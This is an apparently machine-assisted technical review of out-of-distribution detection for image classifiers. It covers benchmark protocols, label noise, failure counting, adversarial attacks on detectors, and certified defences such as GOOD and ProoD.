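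Some researchers also chose their detector's settings using the test outliers, which a user would not have. Zhang and colleagues include the ODIN and Mahalanobis score papers among their examples. When they chose the settings on separate images, the Mahalanobis score did worse than maximum softmax on both near and far inputs for every training set they used. Tuning may not fully explain this reversal of the original results, because their version leaves out the altered inputs and extra layers used to get the best of those results.

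### One protocol

OpenOOD v1.5 removes many of these differences. For the CIFAR sets and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues used a ResNet-18 throughout and trained it three times for each method. The standard schedule was 100 epochs. They used the same trained networks to compute all the scores that leave the classifier unchanged.

They kept three groups of outliers apart, with no class in more than one group:

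- **Training outliers.** For the CIFAR classifiers, they took the 800 ImageNet classes that Tiny ImageNet doesn't use and removed 203 related to CIFAR classes, leaving 597. For ImageNet-200, they used the other 800 ImageNet classes.
- **Validation outliers,** for choosing settings. These came from 20 held-out Tiny ImageNet classes for CIFAR, and from part of OpenImage-O for ImageNet-200.
- **Test outliers,** in near and far groups.

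In the benchmark's first version, the training and test outliers shared classes, which turned detection into ordinary classification. The new split is much stricter, but the validation outliers still come from the same collections as some of the test outliers. Tuning may therefore help a little more on those collections than on ones absent from validation.

The table gives AUROC on near and far inputs, then class accuracy, all in percent. ASH removes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest before computing the score.

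| Method | CIFAR-10: near / far | Accuracy | CIFAR-100: near / far | Accuracy | ImageNet-200: near / far | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 88.03 / 90.73 | 95.06 | 80.27 / 77.76 | 77.25 | 83.34 / 90.13 | 86.37 |
| Energy | 87.58 / 91.21 | 95.06 | 80.91 / 79.77 | 77.25 | 82.50 / 90.86 | 86.37 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.20 / 89.72 | 95.06 | 58.69 / 69.39 | 77.25 | 61.93 / 74.72 | 86.37 |
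| Nearest neighbours | 90.64 / 92.96 | 95.06 | 80.18 / 82.40 | 77.25 | 81.57 / 93.16 | 86.37 |
| ViM | 88.68 / 93.48 | 95.06 | 74.98 / 81.70 | 77.25 | 78.68 / 91.26 | 86.37 |
| ASH | 75.27 / 78.49 | 95.06 | 78.20 / 80.58 | 77.25 | 82.38 / 93.90 | 86.37 |
| Confidence branch | 89.84 / 92.85 | 94.88 | 71.60 / 68.90 | 76.59 | 79.10 / 90.43 | 85.92 |
| Rotation head | 92.68 / 96.62 | 95.35 | 76.43 / 88.40 | 76.03 | 81.59 / 92.56 | 86.37 |
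| CSI | 89.51 / 92.00 | 91.16 | 71.45 / 66.31 | 61.60 | no result | no result |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.82 / 96.00 | 94.63 | 88.30 / 81.41 | 76.84 | 84.84 / 89.02 | 85.82 |
| Multi-level MOOD | no entry | no entry | no entry | no entry | no entry | no entry |
| Masked-image MOOD | no entry | no entry | no entry | no entry | no entry | no entry |

The paper gives no results for either method called MOOD, and neither was on the method list of the *OpenOOD* code page in June 2026. The benchmark has a public leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), which accepts new methods, but version 1.5, from June 2023, was still the latest release in mid-2026.

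### Whether the gain from outliers survives

Outlier Exposure has the highest near AUROC in the table on all three training sets. Its lead over maximum softmax is 6.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.0 on CIFAR-100, but only 1.5 on ImageNet-200. On far inputs, it beats maximum softmax by 5.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 3.7 on CIFAR-100, but trails it by 1.1 on ImageNet-200.

The error rates at a strict threshold show the same pattern on near inputs. *RankOOD* (2026) reprints the benchmark's FPR95 figures, which Zhang and colleagues define as the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. Outlier Exposure cut this rate from 48.17% to 19.84% on CIFAR-10, but only from 54.82% to 52.30% on ImageNet-200. At this threshold, the ImageNet-200 classifier would abstain on more than half of familiar images, with or without outlier training.

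Most of the gain therefore disappears by 200 ImageNet classes. Zhang and colleagues did not test outlier training on the full 1,000 classes because they found it hard to collect training pictures that didn't overlap with the test outliers, and because no such method had been shown to work at that scale.

Their explanation for the CIFAR-100 result is that the 597 training classes resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near sets. If so, Outlier Exposure's average false-flag rate of 30.73% on the near sets could combine very different rates, such as 1% with Tiny ImageNet and about 60% with CIFAR-10. Maximum softmax's rate with CIFAR-10 is 58.91%, so outlier training would not have helped on that set. This split is only a possibility, but it fits the original Outlier Exposure experiments, in which outlier training barely improved a CIFAR-100 classifier's detection of CIFAR-10 pictures.

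Tiny ImageNet and the 597 training classes may also resemble each other in more than the objects they show. Both consist of shrunken ImageNet photographs, while the CIFAR pictures come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so traces of the shrinking could be an unintended cue. On ImageNet-200, the familiar pictures and the training outliers both come from ImageNet, so this cue is missing, and the gain on near inputs almost vanishes. The benchmark doesn't test this explanation.

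Rotation training beats maximum softmax on far inputs for all three training sets, by 5.9, 10.6 and 2.4 points, but on near inputs it does so only for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100's far inputs, it also beats Outlier Exposure by seven points without using any outliers. It is worth considering for users who expect inputs that are clearly unlike the training data, though it needs four passes per picture.

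CSI's results show that equal conditions can still be unfair to a method. Tack and colleagues reported a class accuracy of 94.8% on CIFAR-10 for the labelled version of CSI, but it reached only 91.16% in this benchmark. Its 61.60% on CIFAR-100 is so far below the accuracy of ordinary training that the benchmark probably didn't run the method at its best.

### Unchanged classifiers and newer methods on ImageNet

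ASH has the lowest figures in the table on CIFAR-10 and the highest far AUROC on ImageNet-200. On the full ImageNet with a ResNet-50, its AUROC was 78.17% on near inputs and 95.74% on far inputs, against 76.02% and 85.23% for maximum softmax and 76.52% and 90.00% for rotation training. At this scale, Zhang and colleagues found that scores computed from an ordinarily trained classifier generally did better than special training.

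Altering the ordinary training pictures can also improve detection. AugMix, which blends altered copies of each picture, raised ASH's near AUROC on ImageNet by four points to 82.16% and class accuracy from 76.18% to 77.63%. The AUROC gain is larger than the 1.5 points that outliers gave on ImageNet-200, though the two training sets differ. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training on varied pictures makes the network rely less on patterns that merely happen to accompany a class.

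*RankOOD* proposes a newer method that trains without outliers. It relies on a classifier's tendency to rank even the wrong classes in a typical order. For an aeroplane, for example, the other nine CIFAR-10 classes have a usual order of probability. The method trains the network to reproduce that order, which unfamiliar pictures tend to break. Among pictures classified as aeroplanes with the first eight classes in the right order, the ninth was also right for 92% of CIFAR-10 pictures but only 55% of CIFAR-100 pictures.

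On ImageNet-200, RankOOD had an AUROC of 85.30% on near out-of-distribution inputs and 92.14% on far ones, both higher than Outlier Exposure's. It was well behind Outlier Exposure on near inputs for CIFAR-10 (90.21% against 94.82%) and CIFAR-100 (80.67% against 88.30%). The comparison isn't on equal terms, because RankOOD trained for 300 to 500 epochs and the benchmark's standard networks trained for 100. Longer training could account for RankOOD's lead of less than half a point on near inputs for ImageNet-200.

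### Outliers that aren't outliers

A shared protocol doesn't help if the test pictures have the wrong labels. For example, a photograph from a collection of scenes may have a dog in one corner. If "dog" is a known class, a detector may be right to accept the picture, but the test counts this as a miss.

Suppose that a share $c$ of the test outliers actually show known classes and score just like familiar pictures. If the detector's true AUROC is $A$ and its true miss rate is $m$ with 95% of familiar pictures kept, the test reports

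$$A' = (1-c)A + \frac{c}{2}, \qquad m' = (1-c)m + 0.95c$$

The other error rate suffers more. To catch 95% of the supposed outliers when 10% of them are really familiar, even a perfect detector has to flag half of those familiar pictures, and the same threshold flags half of all the others. These are the figures for a detector that makes no mistakes:

| Mislabelled share | AUROC | Miss rate, 95% of familiar inputs kept | False-flag rate, 95% of outliers caught |
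|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 1.9% | 0% |
| 10% | 95% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 20% | 90% | 19% | 75% |

Mislabelling can also reverse a ranking. With $c$ at 20%, a detector that misses 10% of the true outliers and accepts 95% of the mislabelled pictures has a measured miss rate of 27%. A second detector misses 15% of the true outliers but accepts only half of the mislabelled pictures, perhaps because their style is unusual, and its measured miss rate is 22%. The second detector therefore ranks higher, even though it is worse at both rejecting outliers and accepting inliers.

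Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein built NINCO, a set of 5,879 hand-picked pictures, because earlier ImageNet tests contained noise of this kind (*In or Out?*, 2023). Zhang and colleagues used NINCO as one of their two near sets for ImageNet. They also removed 1,305 overlapping Places365 pictures from the CIFAR tests.

A test set can have correct labels and still be unfair to some detectors. Zhang and colleagues avoid ImageNet-O because its creators chose pictures that fooled a ResNet-50 with the maximum-softmax detector. Comparing detectors on those pictures puts maximum softmax at a disadvantage.

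### Familiar objects in new conditions

A detector that catches every new object may do so by rejecting anything that looks different, including a known dog in fog. Zhang and colleagues test for this by adding changed pictures of the known ImageNet classes to the familiar side:

- ImageNet-C, with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five strengths;
- ImageNet-R, with the classes in other styles;
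- ImageNet-V2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs.

The OOD images stay the same. On the full ImageNet, AUROC on near-OOD inputs fell by more than ten points for most detectors. For the maximum softmax detector, AUROC fell from 76.02% to 60.79% on near-OOD inputs and from 85.23% to 72.32% on far-OOD inputs.

AUROC is an average over pairs, so the near figure can also be used to estimate the AUROC for the changed pictures alone. If they make up about half of the familiar side, their AUROC against the near outliers must be about 46% for the overall figure to be 61%. The detector would then rate a new object as more familiar than a known object in a new style slightly more than half the time.

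MOS had the smallest drop, from 72.85% to 66.17%. This training method first sorts classes into broad groups and then classifies within a group. The best near AUROC in this test was 69.66%, from AugMix training combined with SHE, a score that measures how far the features are from a stored template for each class.

Whether rejecting a changed picture is a mistake depends on whether the classifier would have labelled it correctly. Zhang and colleagues argue that it is a mistake, partly because the classifier loses the chance to recognise the object. But the conventional network's accuracy on the enlarged familiar set was only 54.35%, compared with 76.18% on the ordinary pictures, and a system would benefit from abstaining on the pictures it would get wrong. None of the pictures in the set shows a new class, but the test's AUROC doesn't distinguish harmful rejections from useful ones.

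### The "wrong questions" objection

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that the problem is in what detectors measure, not only in how they are tested. A detector has to decide whether an input comes from outside the training distribution. But uncertainty-based scores instead measure how hard it is to choose among the known classes, and feature-based scores measure how far the input's features lie from those of the training data.

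A classifier trained on cats, dogs and horses may give a wolf a probability of 0.97 for "dog", because wolves closely resemble dogs. A blurred picture of a cat or dog may get 0.50 for each. With maximum softmax, any threshold that accepts the blurred picture also accepts the wolf. A distance score can't separate the wolf from the dogs either if the wolf's features lie among theirs. It may also reject a known dog in an odd pose, whose features may lie far from all the others.

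The paper calls the resulting errors irreducible. A larger network or more training data may make the classifier better at its own task without helping it tell the wolf from a dog. The paper applies the same objection to methods that combine features with logits, such as ViM, to better estimates of the network's uncertainty, and to Outlier Exposure. Estimating the density of inputs directly is closer to the right question, but the paper argues that this approach has its own fundamental limitations.

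The best reply is that these scores, though indirect, should be judged by what the abstention is for. If the aim is to avoid wrong answers, flagging the blurred pet is useful because the classifier would get it wrong half the time. A direct answer may not be available anyway. Fang and colleagues proved that in several scenarios familiar data alone can't determine the right detector, so some indirect sign is unavoidable. A user can measure how often that sign fails on the inputs that matter.

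This reply doesn't cover the wolf, which gets a confident wrong answer, or systems that have to recognise novelty for its own sake, such as one that looks for unknown species. The benchmark results suggest that such cases are common. Even Outlier Exposure puts about one in seven near pairs in the wrong order on ImageNet-200. The objection is therefore a strong reason not to treat a high score as proof that an input is familiar, but a weaker reason to stop using the scores for abstention.

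### Counting the failures a detector prevents

Jaeger and colleagues argue in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) that if abstention is meant to prevent wrong answers, a test can count them. Four separate research fields try to detect a classifier's failures, each with its own metrics and baselines. Classifiers also make mistakes on known objects in new conditions, a major source of failure that studies of new classes in unchanged settings leave out. Jaeger and colleagues consider it unrealistic for most applications to assume that only new classes cause failures.

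An invented example shows how much the choice of test can matter. A classifier receives 1,000 pictures, and two detectors each flag 100 of them. Detector A mainly detects pictures from new classes, while detector B also responds to uncertainty about a picture's class.

| Pictures | Number | Wrong answers without abstention | A: flags | A: failures prevented | B: flags | B: failures prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
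| Known class, clear | 800 | 40 | 40 | 2 | 20 | 10 |
| Known class, blurred | 150 | 60 | 15 | 6 | 50 | 35 |
| New class | 50 | 50 | 45 | 45 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 100 | 53 | 100 | 75 |

A is clearly the better OOD detector, because it catches 90% of the pictures from new classes and B only 60%. But with A, 97 of the classifier's 900 answers are wrong, a selective risk of 10.8%, compared with 75, or 8.3%, with B. A test limited to clear pictures of known classes and pictures from new classes would not have shown B's main advantage.

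The count treats all failures alike, which may be wrong. A leaves five wrong answers on new classes and B leaves 20. If a wrong answer on a new class does more than about 2.5 times as much harm as an ordinary one, A becomes the better choice. The result also depends on how many blurred pictures and new classes the system receives, so the test set needs a realistic mix, or the results need to be reported separately for each group.

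### A test protocol

A user who wants to choose a detector for a particular classifier can combine these lessons in the following order:

1. **Fix the outlier types first.** List the kinds of OOD input that the system is likely to receive, including near ones, before running any detector. Add changed pictures of known classes as a separate group.
2. **Clean the test pictures.** Inspect them by eye for known classes. If there are too many, inspect a random sample from each source and report the mislabelled share.
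3. **Hold some types back.** Use one set of types for training outliers, another for choosing settings and a third for the final test. Separate the collections as well as the classes where possible, so that shared processing can't help the detector.
4. **Set the threshold as in deployment,** using only the data that will be available then. Don't adjust it after seeing the test results.
5. **Report both error rates at that threshold.** Give the share of familiar inputs flagged and the share of OOD inputs missed, with a separate miss rate for each type. With 200 pictures of one type and a miss rate of 20%, the 95% margin of error is about 5.5 points either way, so small differences between detectors mean little.
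6. **Count the failures.** Report coverage and selective risk. For the changed pictures, report separately how many flags fell on correct answers and how many on wrong ones.
7. **Compare with the plain softmax baseline.** Run maximum softmax on the classifier as it was before any special training, with its threshold set so that it abstains on the same share of inputs. Repeat the training several times for any method that retrains the network, and report its class accuracy next to the original's.

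## Detectors under deliberate attack

Even a fair benchmark uses pictures that nobody has altered to fool the detector. An attacker can change a picture's colours slightly to make the classifier accept an unfamiliar picture or abstain on a familiar one. For example, an attacker might try to get a banned picture past a content filter, or overwhelm its human reviewers by making it abstain on many harmless pictures.

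Researchers usually limit the change in each colour value to $\epsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 1. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps, at which a person can still clearly see what the picture shows. Some of the studies below use 0.01, about two and a half steps.

### Why a high AUROC gives no protection

Suppose each input is a single number, with familiar inputs at 0.8 and OOD inputs at 0.2. Two detectors give familiar inputs a score of 10 and OOD inputs a score of 2, so both have an AUROC of 100%. One detector's score rises in a straight line between the two groups, with a slope of 13.3. Moving an OOD input by 0.03 raises its score only to 2.4. The other detector's score has a narrow spike just beside 0.2, with a slope of 300. The same move raises the score to 11, above the score of every familiar input, and AUROC falls to 0%. The original test could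 not reveal the spike because AUROC depends only on the scores at the test inputs.

An attacker can change many more values in a picture. A CIFAR picture has 3,072 colour values. If the score has a slope of either 0.1 or -0.1 with respect to each value, changing one value by 0.03 moves the score by only 0.003. Changing every value by 0.03 in whichever direction raises the score raises it by 9.2. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.17, so a test with random noise would miss this weakness too.

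### Standard and outlier-trained detectors

*Better the Devil you Know* (2019) reports that altered out-of-distribution (OOD) pictures got the label the attacker wanted up to four times as often as altered familiar ones. In its CIFAR-10 example, the classifier gave unaltered OOD pictures a mix of labels with a confidence of 0.53, but labelled altered ones "cat" with a confidence of 1.00.

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakar and colleagues (2022) attacked the detection score directly in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, with perturbations limited to 8/255. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set. The last three rows are defences, which the next part explains.

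| Detector | No attack | Familiar pictures altered | OOD pictures altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, maximum softmax | 97.5% | 44.8% | 17.2% | 0.2% |
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| ALOE, maximum softmax | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

An AUROC near zero means the detector ranks almost every OOD picture as more familiar than almost every in-distribution one. These averages cover eight OOD sets, of which only Tiny ImageNet would count as near-OOD under OpenOOD's classification. One of the eight consists of bird photographs, which is a questionable choice because CIFAR-10 has a bird class.

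Outlier Exposure doesn't protect a detector against deliberate attack. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with it. Its AUROC was 91.1% on CIFAR-100, which is close to the training data, and 97.3% on house numbers, which are far from it. Adversarial changes of at most 0.01 to the OOD images reduced these scores to 0.9% and 0.0%.

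### Adversarial training on outliers

The usual defence is adversarial training, which replaces each training picture with the worst altered version that the training program can find. With outliers, the loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{in}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{out}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} \ell(x'+\delta,\, t)\Big]$$

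where $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, $\delta$ the change to the picture and $t$ the target for outliers. ALOE uses an even split between the classes as this target, as Outlier Exposure does. ATOM, which also selects hard outliers, defends only against altered OOD pictures, so its collapse when the attacker alters familiar ones is no surprise.

But ATOM also did poorly on the altered out-of-distribution pictures it was meant to detect. Meinke and colleagues found it much less robust than its original paper had claimed. When they retrained it for a limit of 0.01, the CIFAR-10 version had an AUROC of 21.7% on altered CIFAR-100 pictures and 24.1% on altered pictures of house numbers. A CIFAR-100 version did better, with 50.3% on altered CIFAR-10 pictures, but its class accuracy was 68.32%, compared with 77.38% for ordinary training. Some training runs produced almost no robustness.

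ATD, the method of Azizmalayeri and colleagues, trains a separate network to distinguish familiar inputs from OOD ones, using features from an adversarially trained classifier. A generator supplies artificial outlier features, and food photographs serve as real outliers. The adversarially trained classifier is essential, since using features from an ordinary one reduced AUROC from 69.3% to 2.9% when both familiar and OOD inputs were attacked.

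In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) argue that the training outliers need to be varied and close to the familiar inputs. A one-dimensional version of their proof shows why closeness matters. Familiar inputs average 0 and test outliers average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can move any input by 0.5. If the training outliers also average 3, the best boundary is at 1.5, and the attacker can cause errors on 15.9% of each group. If the training outliers average 6, the boundary moves to 3. Only 0.6% of familiar inputs are at risk, but the attacker can get 69.1% of the test outliers accepted. Variety matters because training outliers on just one side of the familiar inputs leave the other side undefended.

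RODEO makes its own outliers:

1. Find words close in meaning to each class name, such as "nail" for "screw", and add negative descriptions such as "broken screw".
2. Add noise to a familiar picture, then remove it with a diffusion model while CLIP steers the result towards one of those descriptions.
3. Discard pictures that still match the original class too well.
4. Train a classifier with an extra class for the generated pictures, using adversarial training on both groups.

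How much the generated outliers help depends on how closely ImageNet outliers already resemble the known data. In tests with one known class at a time, replacing ImageNet outliers with generated ones raised the average AUROC under attack from 36.5% to 65.6%. It rose from 1.3% to 68.6% on head scans, but only from 69.3% to 70.2% on CIFAR-10, because ordinary photographs are already close to CIFAR-10 images.

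For CIFAR-10, RODEO's main OOD results are 93.2% without an attack and 69.5% under attack, nearly the same as ATD's. The table's caption labels them as results on CIFAR-100, but the text describes an average over many sets. The average is more likely, because ATD's figures in the same table almost match its figures from the eight-set test. These results are therefore weak evidence of how RODEO performs on near inputs.

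A better test of near out-of-distribution detection splits one dataset's classes into known and unknown groups. On CIFAR-10, RODEO's AUROC fell from 79.6% without an attack to 62.7% under attack, while that of a vision transformer using maximum softmax fell from 96.8% to 1.6%. On CIFAR-100, RODEO's AUROC fell from 64.1% to 35.3%, which is below the 50% expected by chance.

Researchers are still working on more stable features and scores. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (AROS, 2024) draws on Lyapunov stability, which means that a system stays near its resting state after a small disturbance. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) belongs to a family of methods that typically combine the scores of many slightly noisy copies of an input, which can flatten a narrow spike in the score.

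### How interval bounds produce a certificate

An attack shows only the worst alteration found so far. A failed attack may mean that the detector is robust or that the attack is weak. A certificate gives a limit on the detector's output that holds for every alteration within $\epsilon$. Interval bound propagation computes such a limit by passing a range of values through the network instead of a single image.

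Suppose two colour values, $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, can each change by up to $\epsilon = 0.1$, so they range from 0.4 to 0.6 and from 0.1 to 0.3. The first layer computes $h_1 = 2a - b$ and $h_2 = a + b$, and the output is $g = h_1 - h_2$.

- The highest $h_1$ uses the highest $a$ and the lowest $b$, so $h_1 \le 1.2 - 0.1 = 1.1$.
- The lowest $h_2$ uses the lowest values of both, so $h_2 \ge 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5$.
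- The output therefore satisfies $g \le 1.1 - 0.5 = 0.6$.

The bound is safe but loose. The true maximum is 0.4, because $g$ equals $a - 2b$. The bound is higher because it is calculated as if $a$ could be 0.6 for one unit and 0.4 for the other at the same time. This gap tends to grow from layer to layer, so the method works best with shallow networks trained to keep the ranges narrow.

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, apply these bounds to the differences between logits. If no logit can exceed another by more than $d$, then with $K$ classes

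$$\text{confidence} \le \frac{1}{1 + (K-1)e^{-d}}$$

For ten classes, $d = 0.6$ limits the confidence to 17%, and $d = 3$ limits it to 69%. The training method GOOD lowers these bounds on auxiliary outliers. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, a CIFAR-10 network trained with GOOD is guaranteed to have a confidence below 22.7% for every class under any attack within 0.01.

The outlier pool, 80 Million Tiny Images, still contained pictures of CIFAR-10 classes, so GOOD can apply the bound to only the easier outliers in each batch. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the near OOD set.

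| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 90.1% | 84.3% | 13.0% | 0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 90.7% | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| GOOD, bound on 60% of outliers | 90.2% | 88.6% | 42.6% | 34.9% |
| GOOD, bound on 80% | 90.1% | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD, bound on all | 90.1% | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

The model with the strongest guarantee scores 22 points lower than Outlier Exposure on ordinary detection. Accuracy barely changes across the table, but every network in it is relatively simple, and a standard ResNet-18 reaches about 95%.

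Guarantees are much easier to obtain for inputs that are far from the training data. In one test, an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3, nearly a third of the brightness range. A GOOD classifier of handwritten digits had a guaranteed AUROC of 99.4% on grey CIFAR-10 photographs but 3.3% on handwritten letters, although it separated unaltered letters from digits with an AUROC of 99.0%.

### ProoD: certifying a small separate network

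Meinke and colleagues avoid the accuracy cost by certifying only a small network that separates familiar inputs from outliers. An ordinary classifier of any depth still chooses the class. If $s(x)$ is the small network's probability that the input is familiar and $q_y(x)$ the classifier's probability for class $y$, their method, ProoD, returns

$$p_y(x) = s(x)\,q_y(x) + \frac{1 - s(x)}{K}$$

An attacker may push $q_y$ to 1, but intervals limit $s$. With ten classes and an upper limit of 0.3 on $s$, the confidence can't exceed $0.3 + 0.07 = 0.37$. The most probable class stays the same, as with the ideal output of Outlier Exposure.

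The small network is a poor detector on its own. On CIFAR-100 pictures, its guaranteed AUROC was 57.1%, but its ordinary AUROC was only 62.9%. Meinke and colleagues therefore added a constant to its raw output before the sigmoid to give the classifier more influence. In the example, a constant of 3 raises the limit on $s$ from 0.3 to about 0.90, and the limit on confidence to 0.91. Adding the constant improves ordinary detection but weakens the guarantee. They used a constant of 3 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for CIFAR-100.

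The table compares ProoD with Outlier Exposure for changes of at most 0.01 to the OOD pictures.

| Familiar set | OOD set | Accuracy, Outlier Exposure / ProoD | AUROC with no attack, Outlier Exposure / ProoD | Outlier Exposure under attack | ProoD, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 94.91% / 94.99% | 91.1% / 89.8% | 0.9% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (far) | 94.91% / 94.99% | 97.3% / 98.3% | 0.0% | 53.3% |
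| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 77.25% / 77.16% | 77.4% / 76.6% | 0.2% | 17.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers (far) | 77.25% / 77.16% | 92.3% / 91.5% | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| Nine animal groups from ImageNet | Flowers (far) | 97.10% / 97.25% | 96.9% / 96.9% | 0.2% | 57.5% |

ProoD keeps nearly all of the classifier's accuracy and its ability to detect outliers when there is no attack. Its guarantees are weak, and in three of the five rows they are below the 50% that random scores would get under any attack. Its actual results under attack were at most 1.4 points above the guarantees on any dataset, so a tighter proof could raise them very little.

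A guaranteed AUROC also doesn't ensure useful performance at a working threshold. Meinke and colleagues found that when 95% of familiar inputs are kept, no method of the time, including theirs, could give a meaningful limit on the miss rate under attack. They also left altered familiar pictures out of their certificates, partly because robustness to those alterations usually lowers accuracy.

A user can add the small network to an existing classifier without retraining it. When Meinke and colleagues did this, the guaranteed AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 was 44.7%, close to the 46.1% with retraining.

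### Using a detector to catch altered familiar inputs

An OOD detector might also protect the classifier from attack, if altering a familiar picture makes it look unfamiliar. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) tests this idea with SSD, the detector that measures a Mahalanobis distance between self-supervised features. The system keeps a pool of ten models, some of them adversarially trained. It sends suspicious pictures to the adversarially trained models rather than abstaining, and sends all other pictures to the remaining models, which are more accurate on unaltered inputs. It replaces the pool after 1,000 queries.

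The table gives class accuracy on CIFAR-10 under four standard attacks. In the last two columns, the detector flags pictures whose distance is above the 95th or 90th percentile for familiar pictures.

| Attack | One ordinary model | One model with adversarial training | Pool without SSD | Pool with SSD, 95th | Pool with SSD, 90th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.63% | 75.37% | 82.65% | 83.34% | 79.44% |
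| FGSM | 19.98% | 36.62% | 38.78% | 46.82% | 46.82% |
| PGD | 10.13% | 14.47% | 10.28% | 28.19% | 52.04% |
| C&W | 1.25% | 1.34% | 40.91% | 45.08% | 44.67% |
| SPSA | 38.96% | 59.08% | 62.83% | 70.06% | 75.13% |

SSD clearly helps against PGD. At the 95th percentile, it sent 44% of the altered pictures to the adversarially trained models, and at the 90th it sent all of them. Most of the improvement against C&W comes from the pool, which reaches 40.91% without a detector.

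However, these attacks were a weak test of the detector. FGSM, PGD and C&W had access only to the original model, not to SSD or the pool, so nothing in them kept the distance small. Only SPSA could query the whole system. Azizmalayeri and colleagues showed how much an attack's target matters with a defence called OSAD. Its detection AUROC was 81.3% when the attack targeted the classifier, but 54.4% when it targeted the detection score.

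CSI is another detector with contrastive features. When Mirzaei and colleagues attacked its score directly, its average AUROC on single CIFAR-10 classes fell from 94.3% to 2.7%. SSD may be just as vulnerable, but the Morphence-2.0 experiments can't show whether it is.

Those experiments also allowed changes of up to 0.3 per colour value, nearly ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. Larger changes are probably easier for SSD to detect, so its results may not hold for subtle ones.

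Morphence-2.0 counts a flag on an altered familiar picture as a success, while the tests of robust detection count it as an error. For a system that abstains, the flag is correct if the classifier would have mislabeled the picture, as with corrupted or restyled pictures. A fair test would let the attacker target the classifier and detector together, then count the wrong answers that get through and the correct ones the system withholds.
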